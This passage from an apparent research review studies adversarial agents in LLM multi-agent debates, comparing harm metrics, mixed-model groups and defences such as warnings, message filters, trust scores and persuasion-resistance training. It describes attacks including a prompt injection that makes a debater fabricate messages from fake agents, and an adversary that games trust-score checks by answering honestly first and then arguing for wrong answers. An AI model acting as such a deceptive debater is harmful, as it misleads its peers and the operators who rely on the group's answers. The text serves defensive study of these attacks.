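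The factual debates in these studies had at most seven agents, including adversaries. It is still unclear whether the share of adversaries remains the deciding factor in much larger groups, especially if honest agents start to skim or ignore some messages.

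## What a different model adds to the group

Adding copies of the same model reduces the weight of an adversary's vote, but the copies share the same blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that one misleading input can make every copy fail in the same way, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. A different model may notice an error that all the copies miss. But it may also be the adversary, and honest agents that readily learn from a newcomer might adopt its errors just as readily.

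Nilayam and colleagues measured both possibilities in debates with three agents and five rounds. They compared three groups:

- three honest copies of one model
- two of these copies and an honest newcomer running on a different model
- the same two copies and the same newcomer, now arguing for a wrong answer

The last two groups differ only in the added model's instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of making that model adversarial. As an adversary, it argued for a wrong answer, which a program had created in advance by altering the correct one.

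### Two measures of harm

The *harmful-revision rate* is

(honest agents' answer changes that end in a wrong answer) ÷ (all answer changes by honest agents).

Nilayam and colleagues calculate it for the first exchange, when the other agents' first answers are the only new information. They count a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, although it doesn't affect accuracy.

The *flip rate* covers the whole debate. It is

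The measure is the fraction of questions that at least one honest agent gets wrong at the end, among those that all honest agents got right at first.

Suppose two honest agents answer 100 questions, once without an adversary and once with one:

| | No adversary | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 20 | 80 |
| Changes that end in a wrong answer | 18 | 72 |
| **Harmful-revision rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
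| Questions both agents got right at first | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, questions at least one gets wrong at the end | 5 | 20 |
| **Flip rate** | **10%** | **40%** |

The adversary quadruples both the number of harmful changes and the total number of changes, so the harmful-revision rate stays at 90%. Because the rate is already 90% without the adversary, it could rise by at most ten percentage points.

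### What the newcomer changed

The main test used two copies of Llama-3.1-70B and the newcomer gpt-oss-120b on 262 hard mathematics problems. A second test replaced Llama with GPT-4.1. A third used much smaller models, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a two-billion-parameter Gemma newcomer, on school arithmetic. The table shows how many answers the honest agents changed in the first exchange, how many of those changes were harmful, and how accurate the agents were after the last round.

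| Honest agents | Third member | Answers changed | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Another copy | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| | Honest newcomer | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| | Hostile newcomer | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Another copy | 17.9% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| | Honest newcomer | 20.6% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| | Hostile newcomer | 18.4% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
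| Llama 1B | Another copy | 38.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| | Honest newcomer | 42.9% | 74.9% | 43.7% |
| | Hostile newcomer | 48.6% | 86.8% | 33.2% |

With the large Llama model, the honest newcomer cut the harmful-revision rate from 89% to 35%, because corrections rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all answers. Harmful changes also rose slightly, from 11.0% to 14.8%.

When the different model was adversarial, harmful changes rose to 39.8% of all answers, more than three times the share among three copies of the same model. The harmful-revision rate barely changed, as in the worked example, rising by less than one point. Final accuracy fell by about half.

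The 71% probably covers only the two Llama agents. Including the newcomer's own answers would make the comparison unfair, but first-round accuracy was about 44% in all three Llama groups, which would be a strange coincidence if one of the figures included a different model. The two Llama agents therefore probably did improve by reading the newcomer's work.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose 6.6 points when an honest agent joined the group and barely fell when a hostile one did. It was already right about three quarters of the time, so it had less room to improve, and the hostile agent seldom persuaded it. The small Llama model gained 3.6 points with the honest agent and lost 6.9 with the hostile one.

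### How likely the newcomer may be to be hostile

An operator often can't be sure whether a new member is honest. Let *q* be the probability that it is hostile. Compared with keeping the third copy, the expected benefit of letting the newcomer in is

(1 − *q*) × gain − *q* × loss,

where the gain comes from an honest newcomer and the loss from a hostile one. The two sides balance when

*q* = gain / (gain + loss).

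Adding the newcomer helps on average if the probability that it is hostile is below a break-even value. Nilayam and colleagues calculate this value from the harmful-revision rate. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate falls by 53.9 points with an honest newcomer and rises by 0.9 with a hostile one, so the break-even probability is 53.9/54.8, or 98%. It is only 59% when calculated from final accuracy, which rises by 29.3 points with an honest newcomer and falls by 20.0 with a hostile one.

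| Honest agents | Break-even by harmful-revision rate | Break-even by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B | 77% | 34% |

The break-even probability is as high as 98% mostly because of the measure used. The harmful-revision rate started at 89.1%, so a hostile newcomer could worsen it by at most 10.9 points. Even if every change were harmful, the break-even probability would still be 83%. An operator who relied on the 98% figure and admitted a newcomer with a 90% chance of being hostile should expect the Llama agents to end at about 27% accuracy, compared with 42% with a third copy.

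Accuracy is the better measure for an operator who cares about correct answers, but it doesn't always give the lower figure. For GPT-4.1 it gives a higher one, because the hostile newcomer lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

Both calculations weigh a point of accuracy gained and a point lost equally. Nilayam and colleagues note that the threshold is lower for an operator who minds new errors more than missed corrections. If a lost point counts double, the break-even probability for Llama-3.1-70B drops from 59% to 42%. The calculation also assumes that the copy the newcomer replaces is certain to be honest. If that copy might be hostile too, the newcomer compares more favorably.

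### When the group already contains an adversary

A different model could also protect a group that an adversary has already joined. Nilayam and colleagues tested this by making one of three copies hostile, then replacing one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the flip rates. SciBench is a set of university-level science problems.

| Model and questions | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one hostile | One honest copy, one hostile, one honest newcomer |
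|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the Llama group, the hostile copy more than doubled the flip rate, to 31%, while the harmful-revision rate fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.2%. The honest newcomer then cut the flip rate to 6%, less than half the rate among three honest copies.

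The 31% flip rate is for two Llama agents, while the 6% rate is for one Llama agent and gpt-oss-120b. If gpt-oss-120b rarely abandons a correct answer, the rate falls even when the remaining Llama agent is as easy to mislead as before. The earlier comparison probably avoids this problem.

At least one of the two Llama agents flipped on 30.8% of the questions, so on average each flipped on at least 15.4%. If gpt-oss-120b never flipped and the remaining Llama agent behaved as before, at least one of the two would still have flipped on about 15% of the questions or more. The observed rate was 6%, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b also made the Llama agent less likely to flip. However, the questions that gpt-oss-120b also got right at first may have been easier.

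For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives a minimum of 4.6% on mathematics and 3.7% on SciBench. The observed rates, 5.4% and 2.6%, are close enough that nearly all of the improvement could come from the change in which agents were measured. Only the Llama result is good evidence that adding a different model makes the remaining honest agent harder to mislead.

The hostile copy of GPT-4.1 did little harm on mathematics in the first place. When Nilayam and colleagues compared individual answers with and without it, they found 78 cases in which an honest agent ended up wrong only when the adversary was present, and another 78 in which it ended up wrong only when every agent was honest. The adversary sometimes kept the group from correcting a wrong answer, but it also sometimes kept honest agents from changing a correct exact answer into a wrong number.

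This also limits what we can learn from a test of argument quality in the same group. On 100 problems, the flip rate was 7.5% when the adversary gave a bare wrong answer, 5.4% when it asserted the answer confidently, 5.8% when it added a brief reason and 10.0% when it invented a long derivation. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that a committed wrong peer matters more than the quality of its argument. But the adversary had hardly raised the flip rate, so there was little effect for a better argument to strengthen. The result doesn't contradict the much larger effect of training that Ju and colleagues found.

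### A different model or a stronger one

The new model's main advantage may have been its greater ability. No group in the study received an equally capable model of a different kind, or a stronger Llama model, so the results can't show whether the advantage came from being different or from being stronger.

Other research suggests that a model's strength matters a great deal. In logic puzzles where most of the group started with a wrong answer, Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. A stronger honest newcomer can keep defending the correct answer against a wrong majority when a weaker copy would have given in.

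Adding a weaker model to a debate can lower the group's accuracy even if that model isn't adversarial. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, Qwen3-4B alone was right 87.8% of the time. Three copies of it debating one another scored 87.0%, and a debate between Qwen3-4B and two weaker models scored 84.5%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debate can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones, because agents often agree with a faulty argument instead of challenging it.

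A hostile newcomer is probably also more dangerous if it is a stronger model. After the first exchange, a hostile copy of Llama lowered the honest Llama agents' accuracy by 1.5 points, while a hostile gpt-oss-120b lowered it by about eight. This may not hold generally, because Zhao and colleagues found no clear advantage for stronger persuaders in their one-message tests. Honest agents might also conform less to an outsider if they were told which model it was, since Soffer and colleagues found that models conform more to peers labelled as members of their own model family.

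Using different models has some benefit in itself because the group's errors overlap less, but they still overlap. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of judges that run on different models, reports typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the judges. An argument that exploits a common misconception could therefore mislead several different models at once.

A group may not need to debate to benefit from different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among different small models with a plain vote among the same models. In groups of three, debate scored 1.0 point lower on average, and only teams of all strong models did better by debating, by 0.4 points. But voting helps only if the better-informed models can win the vote. Two copies of Llama could outvote gpt-oss-120b, so that group could benefit from gpt-oss-120b's knowledge only through discussion.

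### Other attacks on mixed groups

Few experiments have attacked mixed groups, and most of those did not use persuasion. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) tested a prompt injection that makes one debater invent messages from additional agents, all supporting a wrong answer. On questions about logical fallacies, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 46.7% in a mixed group and from 94% to 78% in a group of identical models.

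The two groups had no model in common, so the mixed group's worse result may not be evidence against mixing models. The mixed group combined DeepSeek-R1 with Moonshot's moonshot-v1-32k, while the other ran entirely on Qwen1.5-32B. The mixed group's percentages also match 13 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the sample may have been tiny.

Which agent is attacked may matter more than which models the group combines. Cui and Du attacked the agent running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Without an attack, the mixed group averaged 93.3% on mathematics, more than one and a half times the accuracy of a group running only on moonshot-v1-32k. An attacker who takes over the agent that provides most of this advantage removes the benefit of diversity as well as one honest vote. Nilayam and colleagues found the same kinds of loss when gpt-oss-120b was the adversary.

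Two studies without debate found that using a variety of models helped. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), agents answered independently and a manager combined their answers. Attacks succeeded less often as the number of underlying models rose from two to eight. The attacker couldn't see the honest agents' answers and had to prepare against simulated ones, which may be harder when the real answers vary more. A larger pool could also have changed the agents' average ability.

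*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompt injections against committees of models that judge by vote. The attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. The larger committees were also more varied. In preliminary tests, committees from a single model family reduced the success rate much less, which suggests that variety helped as well as size.

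No mixed group has yet faced a persuader as effective as the insider that Ju and colleagues trained. They tested it only on groups whose honest agents all ran on the same model, and left mixed groups for future work. The insider had no effect on Gemma-3-12B in the number-line game, so a mixed group might include a member that it can't persuade. That member would help only if it also had the right answer and could persuade the misled agents to accept it.

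## Defences and what they cost

An operator who can't choose a group's members or add a stronger honest model may still be able to change how the honest agents treat the messages they read. The operator can warn them, ask them to review their own answers, hide or downgrade suspicious messages, or train them to resist persuasion. These defences require anything from one extra sentence in a prompt to thousands of recorded debates and access to the model's weights. All of them risk making an agent distrust its honest peers as well as the adversary, in which case the group loses the benefit of debating.

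### Warnings

Amayuelas and colleagues reran their TruthfulQA debates with all five models, this time warning the honest agents that an adversary might try to persuade them. With the warning, final accuracy was higher and agreement with the adversary was lower for most models, but not all, and the researchers concluded that a simple alert is not enough. One likely reason is that the warning gives an agent no way to tell which of its peers is the adversary, so the agent may distrust the wrong one.

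Becker and colleagues tried a more specific warning in their debates with false passages, adding a sentence to the prompt that said the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points if the agents voted on the answer and by up to 28 if the last speaker decided it. The improvement was statistically clear in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

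With only one misled agent, the case closer to a single adversary, the warning helped less. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for one model, on the moral questions. Elsewhere the two uninformed agents usually outvoted the misled one even without the warning. These gains may not carry over to an adversary. The warning can make an honest agent doubt a document it has read, but an adversary would ignore the warning and keep arguing.

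The sentence had little measurable effect on accuracy when the passage was true or absent. The changes ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was statistically clear. Becker and colleagues tested a defence that takes more compute, a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, and it did worse. It changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 or 8 points for two of the three models. Becker and colleagues suspect that the verifier intervened too late, after the agents had already stated their solutions.

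Skipping the debate would be cheaper still, since a three-agent debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the matched vote without discussion used 900 to 4,800. Debate was never significantly better than that vote when one agent was misled, so an operator who expects at most one bad agent may do better to use the vote.

The wording of a warning can matter a great deal. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) paired a leader that had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with an adviser that tried to mislead it. The calculation needs a friction factor, which for this slow flow is 64 divided by the Reynolds number (a quantity that indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent). The adviser insisted on 25 instead of 64, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. Both agents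 ran on GPT-4o mini, with at least 30 runs for each version of the leader's instructions.

| Leader's instructions | Runs in which it rejected the adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| No warning | 0% |
| The adviser is "imprecise" | about 30% |
| Beware of the adviser's misleading advice | 47% |
| The adviser's suggestions have proved wrong in the past | 63% |
| Beware of misleading advice, without the usual request to be concise | up to 87% |

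Without a warning, the leader accepted the wrong formula every time. Telling it the stakes were high, without clearly warning it about the adviser, left it misled in 87% of runs. The differences between the milder and stronger warnings are less certain, since 47% and 63% would be 14 and 19 out of 30 runs, a gap that could easily be chance. The gain from letting the leader write at length was statistically clear. Wiesmeier and colleagues think a leader with more room to write is more likely to solve the problem itself before considering the advice.

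The leader counted as rejecting the advice whenever its final answer differed from the adviser's, so it could reject the advice and still be wrong. When the leader ran on GPT-4o, it never accepted the adviser's answer, but it gave the correct one in only 62% of runs. Leaders running on o3-mini, a reasoning model, never accepted the adviser's answer either. The choice of words may therefore matter mainly for weaker models.

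In a team of two, a leader that rejects all advice gets a perfect score. Wiesmeier and colleagues therefore also tested larger teams, some of them with only supportive advisers. The teams with only supportive advisers did worse than some teams that included a misleading one. Their warned leader kept looking for a misleading adviser when there was none, the discussions grew longer, and more of them ended without a decision. A warning can therefore do harm when there is no adversary, although Becker and colleagues found no clear harm in their debates. This may be because Becker's warning was about a document, while Wiesmeier's told the leader to distrust a teammate.

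Changing the speaking order costs nothing, if the operator knows whom to trust. With one supportive and one misleading adviser, the leader was never misled when the supportive one spoke first, but it was misled in 30% of runs when the misleading one did. (Another comparison in the same paper gives 47% for the second order, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

### Self-reflection

An operator can also ask the agents to examine their own earlier answers before giving new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this self-reflection using GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one adversary and one to five honest agents. On average, it raised the System Defense Index.

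In the debates, an honest agent that the adversary had already influenced became more suspicious of its previous answer and often corrected it. An honest agent that the adversary had not influenced became more committed to its answer, and its peers could then hardly persuade it to change.

The second effect does harm when the agent's first answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that has become confident in an answer may be unable to think of anything new when it reflects, so reflection only confirms the mistake. Their index doesn't reflect this harm because it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Accuracy could therefore improve less than the gain in the index suggests.

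In a similar step in the engineering study, the leader received new instructions after announcing a preliminary decision. It had to review the whole conversation and either confirm the decision or list its doubts. Removing this step did not significantly change how often the adviser misled the leader. By the time of the review, the leader had usually accepted or rejected the wrong formula, and the conversation contained both the adviser's claims and the leader's reply. Letting the leader write more from the start worked much better, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that listeners resist persuasion better when they can reason before replying. Working through the problem again may protect an agent more than rereading the discussion, though both make every round longer and more expensive.

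### Hiding suspicious messages

Computer scientists have long studied networks in which some members may send false information, a problem they call Byzantine faults. When the information is numerical, a common defence is for each member to ignore the highest and lowest values it receives. A few false values then can't shift the others far, as long as most members are honest.

Ju and colleagues adapted three such methods to their debates. In each, the program removes some messages before an honest agent reads the rest and replies as usual. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy with and without the trained insider.

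| Filter | What an honest agent doesn't get to read | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | The dissenting reply whose answer has the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | At most one reply, if a verifier model rates it below the reader's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | Every reply whose author is less confident than the reader | 67.9% | 32.3% |

W-MSR, the best of the three, prevented about half of the loss. Answer options have no highest or lowest value to discard, so this version removes the least popular dissenting answer instead. This works well while the insider is alone, and helps prevent a wrong majority from forming. But once the insider has persuaded two of the three honest agents, each of those two reads two replies that give the target answer and one that gives the correct answer. The filter then removes the correct one, which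 can entrench the wrong majority.

SAC relies on a language model to judge each reply. The insider's messages are well written and seem well argued, so they may persuade the verifier for the same reasons they persuade the honest agents.

CP-WBFT measures an agent's confidence by the probability its model assigns to the answer it declares, not by a score the agent writes. The program forces the insider to declare the target answer, so its measured confidence is typically low, which should make it easy to catch. CP-WBFT still had the weakest result of the three, probably because the filter hides only replies from agents less confident than the reader. An unsure honest agent, which likely needs protection most, may still read the insider's argument. The method also requires access to the adversary's model, which an operator won't have if the adversary runs on someone else's computer.

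When there was no attack, the filters lowered exam scores by at most one percentage point. In the number-line game without an insider, CP-WBFT raised the share of games in which the honest agents agreed from 46% to 72%, while SAC lowered it to 25%. With an insider, the honest agents agreed in about 14% of games whether they used CP-WBFT, SAC or no filter, and in 23% with W-MSR.

SAC also needs a lot of extra computation. In the game, a model rated each of the four messages once for each of the three readers, which added 12 ratings per round to the three honest agents' replies. Since the rating didn't depend on who was reading, four ratings per round would have been enough.

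Ju and colleagues trained their insider against a group without filters and didn't retrain it for any of these tests. An insider trained against a particular filter might learn to get past it, so accuracy under attack would probably be lower than these tests show.

### Trust scores

An operator can tell the reader how far to trust a message's author instead of hiding the message. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, giving the adversary less weight reduces its influence in a group of any size. Abedini and colleagues put this into practice with trust scores from 0 to 1. The program attaches the author's score to each message, and the honest agents have instructions to add up the scores behind each option and follow the option with the highest total instead of the majority. No agent can see or change its own score.

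The scores come from questions to which the operator already knows the answer. Only an agent's first-round answer counts, because its peers can't have influenced it yet. Abedini and colleagues tested three versions:

- *Warm-up.* The agents answer ten test questions before the real work begins. An agent's score is the square of the share it gets right, so 80% correct gives 0.8² = 0.64. Squaring widens the gap between reliable and unreliable agents. The scores then stay fixed.
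- *Spot checks.* Every agent starts at 0.5, and the operator updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions.
- *Both.* The scores start from a warm-up and then change with spot checks.

They also tested an adversary that could identify the warm-up questions and answered them correctly. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three network arrangements and both question sets.

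| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, prepared adversary | Both, prepared adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

When the adversary gave wrong answers throughout, the warm-up reduced its success rate against every model, by more than half in most cases. Spot checks helped four models but made MiniMax slightly more vulnerable.

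The prepared adversary earned a high trust score during the warm-up, and the honest agents had instructions to follow the scores. With GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate rose to 95%, about ten times the rate without any defence. Adding spot checks undid most of this damage and left Ministral and Qwen safer than with no defence, but the other three models were still more vulnerable to this adversary than they would have been without trust scores.

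Abedini and colleagues describe this as a worst case because a real adversary may not know which questions are tests, but it might not need to know. Because only first-round answers affect the score, it could answer every question correctly at first and start arguing for a wrong answer in the second round. Its score would stay high, although the change of answer might look suspicious. An adversary that targets only a few decisions could also be honest about everything else.

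The operator must also run the scoring centrally and have enough questions with known answers on topics close to the real ones. An agent that does well on general knowledge may deserve little trust on a medical question. The spot checks require the operator to already know the answers to a fifth of the real questions, so the group has to debate those questions only to keep the scores current.

### Training agents to hold their position

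Prompts can make honest agents hold on to their views, and this defence doesn't require scoring any agents. When Abedini and colleagues tested such prompts, instructions to be more persuasive gave the most consistent protection, and combining high persuasiveness with high stubbornness gave the strongest. The prompts had little effect on Ministral, the smallest model, perhaps because it didn't follow them reliably. Stubbornness also makes it harder for agents to agree on an unclear question, and a stubborn honest agent that is wrong can pull the others towards its mistake.

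Training can change behaviour more thoroughly than a prompt. Ju and colleagues used their own insider to produce the training material:

1. The insider debates the honest agents, and the researchers record what each honest agent had read at each point.
2. The honest agents' model writes at least four replies to each of these recorded situations.
3. A reply counts as consistent if its answer matches the one the same agent gave, at the same point, in a debate without the insider. Otherwise it counts as swayed.
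4. The model trains on about 5,700 pairs of replies, so that it becomes more likely to write the consistent reply than the swayed one.

Training the agents worked far better than any filter. Under the insider's attack, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 68.8%, almost the 68.9% that the original agents reached without an attack. Without an attack, the trained agents scored 71.3%. The training also raised accuracy under attack by P-RL, a persuader not used in the training, from 42.8% to 68.1%.

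The method teaches the agent to give the answer it would have given without the insider, even if that answer is wrong, and never uses the correct answers. This may be why accuracy didn't suffer. In the debate without an insider, an agent may have accepted a correction from an honest peer, and the training then teaches it the corrected answer rather than its first one.

The main weakness of the test is that the insider did not train again. The agents trained on attacks by an earlier version of this insider and then faced its final version. Persuaders that train against stubborn listeners can learn new tactics, including more frequent lying, so the 68.8% result might not hold against an adversary that keeps adapting. The success against P-RL, however, suggests that the agents learned something more general than how to recognise one insider's style. The operator also needs access to the model's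 weights, which rules this defence out for many commercial models.

### The cost of resisting everything

Ju and colleagues did not directly measure how readily their trained agents accepted a correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) focused on this question in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, training models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate.

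Their training data came from two small models discussing trivia questions. At each turn, the program had the speaker write several alternative replies, and each reply started its own branch of the conversation. The program then gave every reply a score:

score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly below it.

For example, a reply that defends the correct answer and leads to two more correct replies that end their branches scores 3, while one that concedes to a wrong answer and ends the conversation scores 0. A reply that only says "I disagree" can also score well if correct answers follow. The models learned to prefer the higher-scoring reply. For the balanced version, the researchers used equal numbers of examples in which resisting scored higher and examples in which giving way scored higher.

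The next table shows how Llama-3.1-70B did on new conversations. In half of them, the model had a correct answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, it was the reverse.

| Training | Correct when it should resist | Correct when it should give way | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| To accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| To resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
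| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the large model only to resist persuasion almost destroyed its ability to accept a correction. The training didn't even help it resist on these questions, although it did help the two smaller models in the study. The large model's results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs it ended up refusing to answer questions at all.

A test with only misleading arguments would have hidden this problem. On a separate set of conversations that pushed false claims, the untrained model adopted the claim in 61% of cases, the resist-only model in 15% and the balanced one in 23%. An operator who looked only at this result would choose the resist-only model.

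Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determines whether a balanced model changes its answer. In a smaller Llama model, the probabilities assigned to the current answer and the alternative predicted nearly all decisions. How confident each speaker sounded had no significant influence. This should protect an agent from an adversary that confidently defends an implausible answer, such as 12 for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. It would help less with common misconceptions, where the model assigns substantial probability to the wrong answer.

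Over-resistance also harms honest teams. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. Without training, the team's accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the weaker model answered first, because it talked the stronger one out of correct answers. Balanced training of the stronger model largely removed this dependence on order and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. A model trained only to resist made its weaker partner perform worse, because it kept disagreeing whatever its partner said.

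*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* repeated the comparison of resist-only and balanced training on Llama-3.1-8B. Its test, DuET-PD, gives a model three turns of misleading persuasion if its first answer is correct and three turns of valid correction if it is wrong. The questions cover either safety, where the harmless option is correct, or professional knowledge, drawn from MMLU-Pro. The table shows the model's accuracy after misleading persuasion and the share of its wrong first answers that it corrected.

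| | Safety: accuracy when misled | Safety: corrections accepted | Knowledge: accuracy when misled | Knowledge: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Prompt asking for caution | 13.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% | 98.6% |
| Resist-only training | 89.4% | 1.2% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| Balanced training | 76.5% | 70.3% | 9.9% | 89.4% |

On the safety questions, balanced training raised accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the model still accepted most valid corrections. Part of the gain came from better first answers, since accuracy before persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. The model also became much harder to mislead, giving up 14% of its correct answers, compared with 94% before training.

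The same training was much less effective on knowledge questions. The balanced model still gave up 74% of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 97% for the original. Resist-only training cut this to 7%, but the model then accepted only about one correction in seven. No version was good at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections. Models may learn which answers are harmless more easily than which of their facts are right.

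Which version is best depends on how often the other speaker is hostile. Suppose this happens with probability *q*, and that the speaker otherwise always argues for the correct answer. The expected accuracy is then

(1 − *q*) × accuracy after correction + *q* × accuracy after misleading persuasion.

On MMLU-Pro, accuracy after correction was 99.2% for the original model, 93.4% for the balanced model and 45.6% for the resist-only model. The original model does best when fewer than about 40% of speakers are hostile, the balanced model when about 40% to 66% are, and the resist-only model when more are. On the safety questions, the balanced model always does better than the original, and the resist-only model does better than both once about a third of speakers are hostile.

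These thresholds are probably too high for a real debate, because honest peers are sometimes wrong, which makes accepting their advice less valuable. Both training studies used conversations between two speakers, so they don't show how a balanced agent would respond when honest peers and an adversary argue at the same time. With one adversary among several honest agents, though, most of the advice an agent receives comes from peers who are trying to help, and refusing to change its mind does the most harm in that setting.
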